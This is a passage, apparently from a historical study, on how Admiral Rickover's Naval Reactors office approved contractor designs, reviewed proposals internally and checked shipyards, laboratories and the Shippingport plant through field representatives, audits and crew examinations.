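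Headquarters delegated other approvals. The prime contractors approved their suppliers' critical processes, and a joint test group at the shipyard approved many of the documents for testing a new reactor plant. The group had one member each from the shipyard, the ship's crew, the laboratory that led the design and the local Naval Reactors field office. Its decisions had to be unanimous, so the field office's member could block one without referring it to Washington.

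| Item | What it needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant and power system for Prometheus | Headquarters approval | Donald |
| Software development method and programming language | Headquarters approval | KAPL |
| Draft software manual and plan | No approval; sent for information | KAPL |
| Final design of a new reactor plant for a ship | Headquarters approval | NASA |
| Test procedures for a new plant | Headquarters approval, after the design laboratory or shipyard concurred | NASA |
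| List of conditions to meet before a major test event | Unanimous approval by the joint test group | NASA |
| First start-up of a new ship's reactor | Personal authorization by the director | NASA |
| Suppliers' critical manufacturing processes | Prime contractor's approval | NASA |

### Approval with comments

Headquarters could use an approval to give the contractors more work. The references in Hamilton's letter show that in April 2002 a task force from the three prime contractors recommended a way of qualifying shipboard software by criticality level. Headquarters answered almost ten months later, on February 6, 2003, with a letter titled "Approval with Comment and Request for Prime Contractor Action".

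The contractors then had to turn their recommendation, with headquarters' comments, into a standard for the whole program. In September 2004, Knolls sent a version to the other contractors for their agreement. Knolls formally concurred that December and Bechtel Plant Machinery the following March, but Bettis still had not when Hamilton wrote at the end of July 2005. By then, more than three years had passed since the original recommendation, and headquarters had taken less than a third of that time.

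Headquarters had accepted the contractors' idea, changed part of it and left them to write the standard and agree on it among themselves. This kept the work with the people who would have to use the standard. The process was slow, although a standard for classifying software may not have been urgent. The Prometheus reactor choice went faster. Within about thirteen months of joining the project, the contractors had surveyed the possible designs, made their recommendation and received Donald's approval.

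### Changes and deviations

Once headquarters had approved a procedure, workers had to follow it exactly. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director when NASA made its comparison, said that if conditions did not match the procedure, workers had to stop and have the work reengineered. A worker who found an error was therefore not supposed to improvise a way around it, even one that would have worked.

About three months before a test, the shipyard prepared a version of the approved procedure for use on the ship. To change anything in it, the shipyard sent a request to the laboratory. The laboratory could reject the request on its own authority, but if it favored the change, it had to send the request to headquarters for approval.

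That is the path in NASA's flow chart, but NASA also reports that the shipyard proposed changes to test and operating procedures to the joint test group for approval. Presumably the group handled changes that arose during testing, or minor ones, but NASA does not explain which changes went to the group instead of headquarters. The difference matters because a field representative could agree to a change much sooner than headquarters could, but with fewer specialists looking at it.

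People needed permission to continue a test in a different way, but not to stop it. Any member of the joint test group could stop an operation that looked unsafe, and the shipyard's shift test engineer was responsible for stopping one and asking the crew to put the plant in a safe condition.

NASA's space shuttle program set many requirements as goals, knowing that some parts of the shuttle would not meet them, and the program manager signed a waiver for each exception. Each waiver needed a written reason, a review and measures to reduce the risk. Naval Reactors instead tried to set the smallest set of requirements that people could meet, and allowed as few exceptions as possible. Strict compliance depends on achievable requirements, because engineers who cannot meet a requirement need regular exceptions to get any work done, and people stop treating routine exceptions as warnings.

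An organization could ensure that everyone can meet its requirements by making them weak. NASA does not give enough technical detail to rule this out, but it reports that the requirements called for several different safety analyses by different groups and for designs that could withstand multiple failures.

In his foreword to Duncan's history, a former submarine commander recalled that Rickover ordered finished installations ripped out and replaced on the mere suspicion that something was wrong. Even so, Naval Reactors did not require every item to be perfect before work could continue. When a shipyard finished refueling a reactor, reviewers went through the remaining departures from the plan before the plant operated, and either resolved each one or accepted it in writing as open.

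### How a letter could bind the contractor

Headquarters probably sent far too many technical letters to treat each one as a change to the contract. Its software reply of February 6, 2003, is numbered 484 for that year, and Donald's letter of April 20, 2005, is numbered 1,228. If headquarters numbered all its letters in one sequence and restarted it each January, it was sending between 4,000 and 5,000 a year, or about fifteen for each of its engineers. This is a guess from two letters, and the numbering may have worked differently.

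By comparison, Bechtel's laboratory contract had only 131 formal modifications between December 2008 and March 2016, according to NNSA's published contract records, and some of those only provided funding. Federal contracts commonly let a government representative direct technical work within the agreed scope, but only a contracting officer can change the scope or price. Most headquarters letters would have fallen within the scope, since the laboratories worked only on naval propulsion and occasional other projects that Naval Reactors took on, such as Prometheus.

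The contract covers standing rules more clearly than letters about one pump or one test. The current agreement with Fluor Marine Propulsion has an attached list of the government directives that apply to the contractor. NASA notes that the director had legal authority to supervise the laboratories directly, but it does not cite the contract clause that would make a particular technical letter binding.

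The contractors formally addressed their letters to the government offices that administered their contracts. Hamilton wrote to the manager of the Schenectady Naval Reactors Office, the Department of Energy's field office at Knolls, although he was asking for a decision from Washington. The contractual record was therefore kept in parallel with the direct discussions between engineers.

In practice, headquarters could block work without winning a legal argument, because a laboratory needed headquarters' approval to issue a new test procedure or take the Prometheus reactor into its next phase.

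Staff could not give orders, but these letters did not break that rule, because a letter was more than one engineer's opinion. An engineer who telephoned Bettis with a suggestion spoke for himself. Before he could send a letter on the same subject, the other sections involved had to agree to it, and the director received a copy and could put it on hold. The contractor then had a decision from the whole office and a named engineer to argue with if the decision was wrong.

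A letter that approved a recommendation without changes also left the contractor responsible for its own design. Keeping the contractor responsible was harder when headquarters changed the recommendation, and NASA found that the final decision sometimes differed substantially from the contractor's proposal. In those cases headquarters expected the contractor to identify any technical objections even after receiving direction. A contractor that raised none could not easily claim afterwards that the design was entirely headquarters' idea.

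This worked only if contractors were willing to challenge a signed letter. They had often been too obedient in the early 1950s, and a formal decision is harder to challenge than a remark on the telephone. NASA says contractors were expected to object but does not report how often they did, so it is hard to tell whether they were still too obedient under the later system.

### Where the public record ends

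Most of Naval Reactors' technical requirements are classified, and so are its reactor safety analyses. Outsiders can learn who had to approve a specification, but usually not what it said or whether a particular deviation from it was dangerous.

Prometheus is easier to study because it was a civilian project, but some of its records are restricted too. The contractors' final report, which the historical association catalogs as Bettis / KAPL's *Project Prometheus Final Report* (2006), lists two categories of unclassified but restricted material, "Official Use Only" and "Unclassified-Space Nuclear Reactor Information". The association's entry for the report directs readers to OSTI, the Energy Department's archive of technical reports, for documents without these controls. Hamilton's request about software is available to anyone on OSTI. Donald's letter approving the reactor is on the association's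 website, but only verified alumni can download it, and everyone else gets a summary.

The Prometheus letters also come from an early stage of design, when changes cost little. In both replies described here, headquarters approved what the contractors had recommended. A letter that rejected a warship component shortly before delivery, or refused a shipyard's request for a deviation, would be better evidence of how the system worked under pressure, but it would probably contain design details that the Navy keeps secret.

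## How headquarters engineers reviewed a proposal

Several people at headquarters worked on each contractor recommendation, and Rickover deliberately made their responsibilities overlap. From 1949 he had technical groups and project officers supervising mostly the same contractors, so that he could check one against the other. Someone in a technical group might catch a technical problem that a project officer had missed or failed to report, and Rickover could expect the project officer to complain if the technical group overlooked something. The overlap caused friction inside the office, and the laboratories had to answer questions from both sides.

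Duncan, who later saw the process from the business section, describes how the three groups looked at a failed component around 1980. The technical engineers wanted to know why it had failed and what that meant for other ships, the project officer worried about the schedule, and the business section looked at the money. In 2003 NASA found that a problem with a fluid component still went to the section for that component, the section for fluid systems and the project officer for the ship. Specialists in materials or reactor safety might also join them.

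### A failed valve

Suppose that a valve in the coolant system of a new submarine does not close fully during a test at the shipyard. The laboratory finds wear on the seat, the surface that the moving part of the valve presses against, and recommends a harder alloy. The case is invented, but the people in it had these jobs at headquarters, and they would probably have asked questions like these:

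| Who | Likely questions |
|---|---|
| Valve section | What wore the seat down? Did the manufacturer follow the drawing? Which other valves have the same seat? |
| Fluid systems section | How much water leaks past the valve? Can the crew close another valve to stop it? |
| Materials section | Will the new alloy crack or corrode in hot water? Will worn particles pass through the reactor and become radioactive? |
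| Reactor safety section | Is the plant still safe if this valve sticks open and something else fails at the same time? |
| Project officer for the new submarine | Can the shipyard replace the valve before the next test? What other work will that delay? |
| Project officer for submarines in commission | Do ships at sea have this valve, and can they wait for their next overhaul? |
| Business section | Does the manufacturer or the government pay? How many spare valves have the old seat? |

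The answers could easily conflict. The materials section might want months of corrosion tests on the new alloy. The project officer for the new submarine might prefer to install another valve of the old type and change it later, but the valve section might not accept the old type until someone explained the wear.

The technical engineer, the project officer and the business specialist had usually known each other for years, and according to Duncan they could normally agree on what to do. They explained the alternatives and their consequences to Rickover, who decided. Rickover would also have heard from the contractor and from his own field representative.

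Reviewers with different jobs are more useful than the same number who all read the laboratory's analysis the same way. The project officer for submarines in commission might remember that a similar valve had failed for a reason the laboratory had not mentioned. Almost all the project officers had been field representatives at shipyards, so they had seen how components failed in practice. But the reviewers were less independent than the table suggests. Nearly all had joined headquarters early in their careers and taken the same courses in reactor engineering, so they could all have learned the same mistake.

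### The pinks

In July 1949 Rickover ordered the office's stenographers to give him a pink carbon copy of everything they typed, including unfinished drafts. He read these "pinks" at the end of each day and wrote comments on them, many about bad grammar or vague wording. Some documents went through two or three marked-up drafts.

The pinks trained people to write clearly and let Rickover see what his staff were about to tell a contractor. If an engineer had drafted a poor answer to a laboratory's question, Rickover could sometimes stop it before it went out and committed the office. The drafts also prompted him to ask questions, often about unexamined assumptions.

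By 1980 young engineers drafted most of the correspondence. Their section heads could say they disagreed with a draft, but neither they nor the project officers could change or hold back the pink, the copy that went to Rickover, so he read what the junior engineer had written.

*The Rickover Way on Executing a Major Program* (Wegner, 1994) lists 73 principles for running a large government program. William Wegner, who was Rickover's deputy from 1964 to 1979, told directors to use the pinks and to read all the outgoing mail and none of the incoming. He gave no reason, but an office presumably makes its commitments in outgoing letters, and a director can still correct them. Rickover himself seems to have read incoming mail, since Duncan reports that a secretary put a new stack of mail on his desk every few hours.

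### Questions and letters that nobody had answered

Rickover could not learn from the pinks about replies that nobody had started to write, so each morning he received a summary of how many letters were unanswered, how long each had been in the office and who was supposed to reply. The summary also gave the figures for previous days, so he could see whether a section was catching up. A section head with a large backlog was likely to be summoned quickly to explain it.

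Rickover's own questions went through a separate system. Jean Scroggins, the "J-item engineer" (J for Jean), wrote each one on a slip, sent it to the right section and made sure an answer came back in a reasonable time.

Both systems measured whether people had replied and how long they took, but could not measure whether the replies were right. An engineer with an old letter on the morning list had a reason to finish it quickly. The pinks and the other sections' comments protected against hasty answers.

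### Arguments in which silence meant assent

When a question was very important, Rickover called in his senior staff to argue about it. He could seldom schedule these meetings in advance, and he chose the participants to suit the question. Rank and age did not matter. Everyone, including Rickover, had to defend his position on technical grounds, and no technical question was too embarrassing to ask. Some meetings settled the matter quickly and others became shouting matches. By 1980, a few engineers would sometimes set up a diagram or component mock-up in the conference room outside his office before he came in, and he interrupted as soon as anyone was vague.

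Rickover treated silence as assent, and someone who disagreed but said nothing would eventually have to explain himself. If an engineer argued and lost but still thought he was right, Rickover expected him to raise the issue again later, even if he got a tirade for reopening a question the group had settled.

These habits came from Rickover's time as a junior officer, when he worked for superiors who made technical decisions they did not understand and presented them so that no one would dare to object. He wanted to stop his own staff from deferring to senior people in this way.

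But people also keep quiet because they are afraid, and Rickover was now the superior they might not dare to contradict. Counting silence as assent could make a frightened engineer appear to agree. The right to reopen an argument helped only people who could bear being shouted at again. Wegner's advice suggests that the office tried to keep such people, since he told directors to get rid of anyone who always agreed with them. Duncan mentions arguments audible some distance down the corridor, but he does not say how often they changed Rickover's mind.

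Rickover could also get a second opinion from outside headquarters. Wegner recommended having more than one contractor and setting them against each other on technical issues. In 2003 the director could still ask the head of either laboratory for an independent assessment. A second opinion was useful when headquarters engineers disagreed about something they could not test in Washington.

### Concurrence

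The people involved in a proposal had usually reached a broad consensus before the recommendation reached Rickover, so most proposals did not need a shouting match. When he trusted them from long experience, he sometimes only glanced at the recommendation to see whether they had concurred. At other times he argued the opposite side and pressed them on every reason until he was sure they knew what they were talking about. They could not predict which he would do, so it was risky to concur with something they had not read properly.

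By 2003, according to NASA, critical decisions required the concurrence of the project's manager and all the appropriate managers for systems, components and technical support. So one section could not approve the new valve seat while another was still waiting for the corrosion tests.

Collecting signatures can make a review worse if each signer assumes that someone else has checked the difficult part. Rickover wrote of responsibility that "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished," in a passage that NASA reprinted. Engineers answered for their decisions throughout their careers, and this rule was a believable threat because many of them stayed in the office for decades. It would have meant much less if reviewers had left every two or three years.

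### Technical advice, cost and schedule

Rickover assigned different people to defend technical advice, schedule and money, but Duncan reports that he also insisted on considering the financial and contractual effects of every technical decision. Each technical section was responsible for its own orders, cost estimates, delivery dates, contract terms and budget, because Rickover thought technical and financial discipline were inseparable.

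The head of the valve section therefore had to know the price and delivery date of a new valve seat. This made it harder for him to recommend a part that no manufacturer could deliver, but it also put some pressure on his technical judgment, since someone responsible for a delivery date may find reasons to accept a doubtful part. The project officer and the business section partly relieved that pressure because they could argue for the schedule and the budget, which left him freer to argue for the quality of the valve. Rickover could then hear the drawbacks of each choice before he decided.

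Wegner thought a director had to solve both technical and "political" problems but should not confuse them. He did not define political problems, but they presumably included disputes with Congress or with a senior officer who wanted his ship on time. If Rickover approved the old valve to satisfy that officer, he should at least have known that nobody had given him a technical reason to approve it.

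The schedule could also be part of the technical question. An engineer could not have given useful advice on the heat pipes for NASA's spacecraft, for example, without considering the launch date.

### The errors Rickover found

Rickover seldom gathered the section heads, but when he did, he went through their mistakes. One was that young engineers too often proposed changes to specifications or procedures without understanding the reasons for them. A requirement can look pointless because it has worked. For example, if a procedure requires the crew to open a valve slowly and no pipe has burst for ten years, a new engineer may see only the lost time. The "Why?" documents that headquarters later encouraged would have helped engineers who looked for them.

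Young engineers also forgot that sailors would run the plants. An engineer at a desk can follow a complicated procedure that a tired crew would get wrong. Wegner similarly told designers to accept that operators would make mistakes and to allow for them.

Another common error was settling with a contractor too early. Engineers under time pressure worked out a proposed agreement before Rickover had considered the matter from every side. He thought they were taking over a responsibility that was not theirs. Early agreements also made the later review less useful, because a section that objected to the design would also have to undo a deal. The morning list of unanswered letters may have encouraged such agreements, since they cleared a backlog quickly.

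The most serious failure Duncan describes involved a series of minor problems at one site, some of which everyone knew about. An investigation eventually found that the manager was having trouble handling the work and that the situation had become serious. Neither the field representatives nor the engineers in Washington had analyzed the problems together and realized what they meant.

Overlapping sections were poorly suited to finding this pattern, because they put several people on one question, such as why a valve had leaked, while the evidence was spread over many small questions with different people working on each. Every reviewer could have handled his own part well and still missed the pattern. Wegner warned directors not to dismiss small signs of a technical problem, because big problems always have precursors. That is probably true, but it does little to help a reviewer tell in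 advance which small signs matter, since most small problems never turn into big ones.

### The load on Rickover

Rickover had more of the information than anyone else, so he had the best chance of connecting such problems. The arrangement also gave him a lot to read and hear. Nineteen section heads and project officers reported directly to him, and he ridiculed the management theory that nobody could supervise more than five or six people whose work was connected. Contractors and field offices also telephoned on fixed days. Duncan's figures add up to ninety scheduled calls a week, which would have taken fifteen hours at ten minutes each, though Rickover sometimes hung up without a word when the caller had nothing to report.

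He was then about 80 years old and responsible for around 150 reactors. He could not put off the mail or the pinks. A messenger met him at the dock after sea trials with a briefcase full of office documents, and he sometimes worked on his mail within hours of an operation in the hospital. Wegner thought a director should be willing to work 80 hours a week without vacations.

Rickover made all the decisions himself, so he could act quickly when he wanted to, but some of his staff thought he took too long over some of them. He kept up with the number of decisions by trusting experienced people on many questions and examining a few closely himself. This saved time, but it worked only if he noticed which recommendations needed a closer look, and a proposal that everyone had signed could still be wrong.

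Rickover could also bypass his own review. When he heard about a problem, he might call a contractor at once and set off events that were hard to stop. His staff had to consult the other sections before committing the office, but nobody could make him do so. Some staff could not stand the pace and left exhausted, a few of them bitter.

### Review under later directors

Rickover's successors kept one final decision-maker. In 2003 about 40 people, including the heads of field offices and contractors, reported directly to Admiral Bowman, no fewer than had reported to Rickover. But NASA also reports that technical authority belonged to individual managers of systems and components. The heads of field offices and contractors had to speak with the director only once every two weeks, whereas most of Rickover's callers had telephoned two or three times a week. These changes probably reduced the director's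 workload, though NASA did not measure it.

The rule about silence changed more clearly. Under Rickover, people who disagreed had to speak up or count as agreeing. By 2003, managers were responsible for making sure that someone examined the question critically even if nobody disagreed. The later rule is better for a large office because it does not depend on the most junior person being brave enough to object.

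Headquarters also used training to encourage dissent. From 1996 Knolls ran a seminar on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and more than 5,000 people in the naval nuclear program had taken it by May 2003, when the NASA team attended. The three-hour session covered the failure of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the events that led up to the accident. Participants then discussed what engineers should learn from the accident. Instructors stressed that managers had to seek out minority opinions.

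A seminar cannot show that people disagreed with the director when it mattered, and NASA learned about the reviews mainly in meetings with Naval Reactors staff. The choice of the spacecraft reactor is better evidence, because the director received the minority's case for heat pipes and answered it. But that case came from the laboratories, so it is weaker evidence about whether a headquarters engineer could safely tell the director he was wrong.

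## How headquarters checked the work it had approved

When the Navy began building nuclear ships, Rickover assumed he could rely on industry's existing standards and procedures. He soon found that manufacturers and shipyards treated many of the standards as goals and the procedures as guides. Headquarters could therefore approve a way of welding a pipe, but to know how the welder had done it, headquarters had to rely on the contractor's report or send someone to look.

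Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, told a House subcommittee that many manufacturing steps needed an independent check and a signed certificate that the step was done properly. Headquarters also kept its own people at the laboratories and shipyards, and sent outside teams to audit the yards. At one civilian power station, it kept a representative in the control room around the clock.

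### The laboratory field offices

The field offices at Pittsburgh and Schenectady each had an administrative section for money and contracts and a technical section for test procedures and similar matters. According to Duncan, the administrative and technical representatives both reported directly to Rickover, so an office manager could not decide what Rickover heard from them.

The Pittsburgh office was on the same site as Bettis and dealt with the laboratory every day, mostly about finance and administration. It also did technical work, for example during the startup of the Shippingport power station in 1957. Lawton Geiger, the office's manager, negotiated with the electric company over who would be responsible for the first tests. When the plant was ready to hand over, the Bettis project manager notified Lieutenant Commander Donald Iselin, Geiger's project manager. Naval Reactors staff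 then found gaps in the procedures, and people from the Pittsburgh office, Washington and the plant worked with the contractors for most of a night to fill them.

This suggests that the laboratory offices made sure contracts, test procedures and preparations were in order, while the technical sections in Washington judged the designs. The division may have been less clear in practice, since Duncan describes the laboratory offices' work in much less detail than the shipyard representatives'. A laboratory's main product was harder to inspect than a shipyard's, because a field representative could see dirt in a pipe but not a bad assumption in a calculation. To find bad assumptions, Rickover depended more on his headquarters engineers and on the other laboratory.

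Naval Reactors now has a single field office for the laboratories, and outsiders sometimes check the same work. For example, the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General addressed its 2016 audit report, *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities*, to the manager of that office.

### The shipyard representatives

The head of a shipyard field office, known locally as the "NR Rep", had to spot problems before they became serious. A few small incidents could mean that the yard had poor managers or unqualified workers. He telephoned Rickover at least twice a week and wrote to him once a week. He had to call even when he had nothing to report, so that the office had a record of the contact.

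The representative's weekly letter came with separate reports by his assistants, who inspected ships at the pier and work in the shops. If an assistant found dirt in a pipe that was about to go into a submarine, he wrote and signed his report before the representative saw it or knew what it was about. The representative could add that the yard had since cleaned the pipe, or cross out the paragraph if he thought the matter was minor, but he could not change the words and had to leave them legible. Rickover therefore received both the assistant's account and the representative's opinion of it. These rules made it hard for a representative to soften bad news, which he had reason to do if he had just told Rickover by telephone that the work was going well.

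Rickover read the letters, underlined parts and sent them on for action. Reports that listed no faults made him suspicious, because the writer might not have been looking. His suspicion probably encouraged some assistants to pad their reports with trivial faults, which may be why representatives could cross items out.

A representative could tell the contractor what was wrong but not how to fix it, for the same reason a headquarters engineer couldn't. But Rickover also expected him to make things happen, and thought the post required "God-like qualities". An experienced representative must sometimes have known how to fix a problem and had to wait while the yard looked for the solution.

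The representative also had to resist being won over by the people he was watching. He saw them every day, and they had reasonable explanations for delays. They could tell him that only he and they understood the real causes, which may sometimes have been true. Rickover thought a representative who accepted these explanations was making a judgment that belonged to Rickover. He watched for signs of this and barred field staff and their families from socializing with contractors.

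The ban could not stop a representative from sympathizing with the people he worked beside. But Rickover could compare the representative's account with those of the assistants and the contractor, and auditors from outside the yard could find things the representative had missed.

In his foreword to Duncan's book, the former submarine commander recalls that the representatives became known as "Rickover's spies". All this reporting might well have led a shipyard foreman to tell a representative less than he would tell a colleague, leaving the representative to find more of the problems himself.

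Naval Reactors still has field representatives. Its *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026) lists them under personnel in the table of contents.

### The week-long shipyard audit

In 1968 Rickover brought Gene Rogers, his representative at Pearl Harbor, back to Washington to oversee shipyard matters. Rogers visited several yards with Wegner and concluded that the only way to improve them was to inspect, correct what was wrong and write down the practices that worked. Over the following years Rogers, Wegner, Rickover and another engineer, David Scott, developed a standard audit.

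By 1980 the audit lasted a week and the yard knew about it a month or two in advance. The auditors tried to measure the work against written instructions instead of their own opinions of good practice. This made their findings harder to dismiss, although the value of such an audit depends on the quality of the instructions. The team had about a dozen members, three of whom dealt only with radiation control. Some of the team had taken part in as many as thirty audits. Rickover borrowed specialists from other sites, but the only people he took from the yard itself were Naval Reactors staff.

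In one of these audits, which Duncan describes, the local representative briefed the team on Monday morning, knowing that it would also judge his performance. He thought the yard had too few test engineers and that the strain was beginning to show. The shipyard commander and his staff then gave their own view of the problems.

Meanwhile a specialist from Knolls was checking the yard's X-ray films of welds. After several hours he had found one misfiled film, which was correctly labeled. Another visitor examined the ultrasonic tests of brazed joints, which workers make by melting a filler metal between two parts. He checked the result for every such joint on one submarine that came under Naval Reactors' authority, rather than trying to cover every ship since the last audit.

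The auditors also did a "vertical audit", following one fairly complicated job from beginning to end. For a valve replacement, an auditor would start with the first work order and the signature of the engineer who authorized it. He would check which drawings, manuals and tools the workers received, and how the yard bought the material and controlled its quality. He would continue to the final signature, which on some documents certified that the signer had personally watched the work. The vertical audit was a good way to find mistakes made when one department handed the job to another, which inspecting one department at a time can miss. But it covered only one job, and the auditor could not assume that the yard had done the rest the same way.

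Some oddities had innocent explanations. One auditor found a job marked satisfactorily complete before anyone had tested the component, but the yard could not test it until the larger system around it was running again.

The auditors also looked at how the yard checked itself. Its quality-assurance group showed preliminary findings to the people it had just audited. This let them correct errors, but a Washington engineer warned that they might also press the group to change its conclusions. The Naval Reactors team gave its own report to the yard before Rickover discussed it, but the yard had no authority over the team.

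Advance notice gave the yard's managers time to clean the shops and brief the workers. They would have had more trouble improving months of old records without falsifying them, so a staged performance was a greater risk when the auditors watched people work. Two auditors attended an examination of a man who wanted a better-paid job in radiation control. The examiners asked what he would do if a hose broke and spilled slightly radioactive water on the floor of a dry dock. Rickover later asked how the team knew that the yard had not chosen its best candidates for the audit, but Duncan does not record an answer.

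By midweek the auditors had a list of problems. Constant changes to work documents were overwhelming the production group, the response to a radiation drill was slow, and the test for crane operators reused old questions. Many of the best engineers were in offices when the yard needed them on the waterfront. The auditors asked the commander and his staff for specific facts but left it to Rickover to press them about the causes.

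The team worked until 2:30 on Friday morning so that the commander could read the full report before Rickover arrived that afternoon. Rickover went through the most important items with about two dozen officers and civilians. He spoke mainly to the civilians, because the officers would soon move to other posts. He said he had heard many promises to do better but seen few results, and asked why he should believe these.

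Rickover sometimes doubted that the audits did much good, because a yard could lose its gains as soon as a less competent commander took over. An audit could show that the yard's best engineers were in the wrong place, but someone still had to keep those engineers on the waterfront after the audit team left. Duncan gives no figures showing whether the same faults came back.

The reports could be much harsher than Rickover's public statements. In December 1977 he signed an inspection report that strongly criticized radiation control at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard. Two months later he told Congress about the strict controls that protected workers there. After an antinuclear group obtained the report, a congressman asked him to explain the difference. Rickover answered that Portsmouth had met the federal rules but could do better. His explanation is plausible, and it suggests that inspectors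 kept criticizing a yard after it met the legal minimum. It also means that outsiders could not learn how a yard was doing from testimony alone.

The technical standards were the same at private yards, but the auditors had to word their recommendations more carefully. A careless suggestion might seem to change the contract, and the company could later use it to claim more money.

Naval Reactors still carries out similar week-long evaluations. In June 2022, Electric Boat, the submarine builder in Groton, Connecticut, gave its employees three weeks' notice of one. The Groton Weekly Information Bulletin (2022) said the result would be a major factor in Naval Reactors' decision whether to renew the company's license to handle radioactive material. Specialists from headquarters and the local representative's office were to carry out the evaluation. They returned in May 2023 and inspected work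 sites, watched work in progress and interviewed employees, according to The Groton Weekly Information Bulletin (2023).

### Examinations at sea

Headquarters also had to check the crews that ran the finished reactors. Its engineers originally questioned the crews before a new reactor started up, after refueling and during normal service. Headquarters planned to examine every operating ship once every two years, but by 1964 the number of ships was becoming too large for the Washington staff to keep up.

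Wegner worked out a way to transfer the examinations to officers from the nuclear fleet. Rickover was reluctant to trust another group with safety, so he kept the right to choose every examiner and received a copy of each report. The fleet eventually had five boards, which examined each ship at least once a year. Most ships got about six months' notice, but one with a poor record might get only 48 hours.

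Each submarine board had four officers. They read the ship's records, ran drills such as a sudden reactor shutdown, questioned the crew and crawled under the machinery with flashlights. An examiner who disagreed with the other three about a grade had to explain his reasons and keep discussing it until he persuaded them or they persuaded him, because he might have been the only one standing where he could see a mistake.

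When a ship's grade fell in any category, the captain had to write to Rickover explaining why and what he would do about it. Headquarters could therefore check far more ships than its own staff could visit. But the examiners were Navy officers judging other Navy officers, so Rickover's control over their selection was important.

### The representative at Shippingport

The Shippingport Atomic Power Station in western Pennsylvania was the first full-scale nuclear plant designed solely to advance civilian power. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the reactor, which Bettis had designed under Rickover's direction. The Duquesne Light Company, a Pittsburgh utility, operated the plant and sold the electricity. Duquesne had customers to supply, so it might be reluctant to shut the reactor down.

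Under the contract, Duquesne would take over the plant as soon as it produced enough steam to connect its generator to the grid. In September 1957 Geiger wrote that this was too early, because nobody would yet have tested the reactor properly at different power levels. Philip Fleger, the head of Duquesne, was offended. The Commission had been training his staff for three years, and he saw no reason to change the contract.

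On December 9 the two sides agreed that Duquesne would take over on time but would shut the plant down if either side thought a question during the tests involved safety. Rickover then decided this was too weak. On the night of December 17, with the turbine already up to speed, he stopped the start-up. He wanted the agreement to require that a government representative always be present, with his own authority to shut down the plant or otherwise make it safe.

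Duquesne's staff accepted that the government owned the reactor, but they feared the representative would use this authority without properly considering the company's network. The two sides settled the dispute by choosing Iselin, whom Rickover, Duquesne and Westinghouse all trusted, as the first representative. The generator went into service the next day. Rickover and Fleger soon extended the arrangement to the whole life of the contract.

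By 1982 the office at Shippingport had a manager, two assistants and five duty representatives, who took turns in the control room. The duty representatives were mostly current or former enlisted men with excellent records on nuclear ships. Rickover interviewed them himself. They then had to pass an eight-hour written exam at the plant and an oral exam in Washington before they could stand watch alone.

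While on watch, a representative followed each reactor procedure step by step, toured the control room every hour and recorded what he found. He could do nothing else, not even update a manual, and could leave the room only under an approved emergency procedure. If the operators became informal, he had to tell Duquesne's shift supervisor. His instructions stood on a tripod, angled so that he could read them and still see the room.

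Rickover also tried to prevent friendships between the representatives and the people they watched. He banned first names, slang and joking in the control room, and any social contact with Duquesne or contractor employees outside it. Work schedules kept a representative from always sharing a shift with the same operators. These representatives led stricter lives than most shipyard representatives, presumably because a man in a quiet control room had little to do for hours except watch and talk.

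### Two shutdowns

The representatives used their authority to shut down the plant only twice in the roughly 25 years before the reactor stopped running in October 1982, both times in 1958. On March 15, the representative on watch shut it down because he thought Duquesne was cooling the reactor too quickly. On June 10, a representative kept it shut down until the company corrected faults in the nuclear instruments.

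Rickover took this record as proof that a government representative was no great burden on a well-run plant. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, he described the arrangement to a group of utility executives. One objected to an outsider who could disrupt his whole network, but a Duquesne executive conceded that the requirement had not been onerous. Duquesne had originally fought the requirement, so the concession is fairly good evidence that the burden was small.

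The representatives' contribution to safety is harder to measure. Duquesne's operators may have become so competent that nobody needed to intervene, or they may have been more careful because someone was watching. A representative could also have hesitated to shut down a power station when he should have. The count of two shutdowns leaves out any mistakes the operators corrected after a representative spoke to their supervisor, and Duncan gives no count of those.

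Rickover often told congressmen and utility officials that the representatives deserved much of the credit for the plant's record. Some of his engineers thought he overdid this. They agreed that the representatives' work was important but gave more credit to the people who designed, developed and built the plant. Rickover replied that one incompetent person could wreck a plant no matter how good its design was.

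His reply explains why he wanted someone on watch, but it does not really answer the engineers. A good design gives operators more time to notice and correct a mistake, so design also affects how much harm an incompetent person can do. Shippingport never produced power without a representative in the control room, so its record cannot show how much the representative contributed to its success.

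## Why contractors accepted a refusal

The government representative at Shippingport could stop the reactor because Duquesne had agreed in writing that he could. Bettis and Knolls had less choice about accepting a refusal. When headquarters rejected one of their designs, headquarters' engineers usually knew enough to defend the decision, and the same office controlled the money for the next design. By the end of Rickover's tenure, neither laboratory had another customer. Congress also protected Rickover, so a contractor could not easily outlast him.

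### Engineers who knew the subject

Rickover told a Senate subcommittee in January 1958 that the government needed people at least as capable as those in industry, and that a contractor should never dominate a government project. He found his first engineers in the Navy and among people who had worked for him during the war. But naval officers normally changed jobs every few years, which he thought was too short to master nuclear technology. Some resigned from the Navy so that they could keep working for him.

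In 1957 Rickover began recruiting from the Naval Reserve Officers Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. He asked its professors for their best students and took 19 or 20 of the two dozen or so they suggested. Recruits had to volunteer, hold a technical degree, usually in engineering, and pass interviews with headquarters engineers and with Rickover himself. They owed the Navy four or five years of service, after which he invited the good ones to stay.

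New engineers spent their first six to twelve months learning on the job in Washington, with a ten-week course on subjects such as reactor physics and safety. Then they went to the school at Bettis for six months. Duncan puts the classes there at more than 560 hours, with two hours of study for every hour of lectures. After this year to eighteen months of training, a recruit might have less than three years left to serve.

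The training was worthwhile mainly because so many people stayed. When Rickover left in 1982, the hundred most senior people had been in the program for an average of fifteen years, and the twenty division heads for an average of twenty. Duncan also lists the years when 21 section heads entered the program, which give an average of about 22 years' service. The newest had joined in 1970. People told Duncan they stayed because the engineering was demanding, decisions came quickly and the work mattered to the country. Duncan was working in Rickover's office, so he probably heard more from people who liked the program than from those who had left.

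These engineers did not rotate as other naval officers did, so a contractor who disliked a decision could not expect a more lenient replacement in two years. If they had rotated, a laboratory could have waited and asked again, and the new reviewer would have had to rely on the laboratory for the history of the problem.

However, long service cannot explain why contractors accepted the early refusals. When Rickover rejected the silver-cadmium control rods in 1952, his office was four years old and nobody had much experience with naval reactors. Poor test results and a good general knowledge of engineering must have been enough to persuade them.

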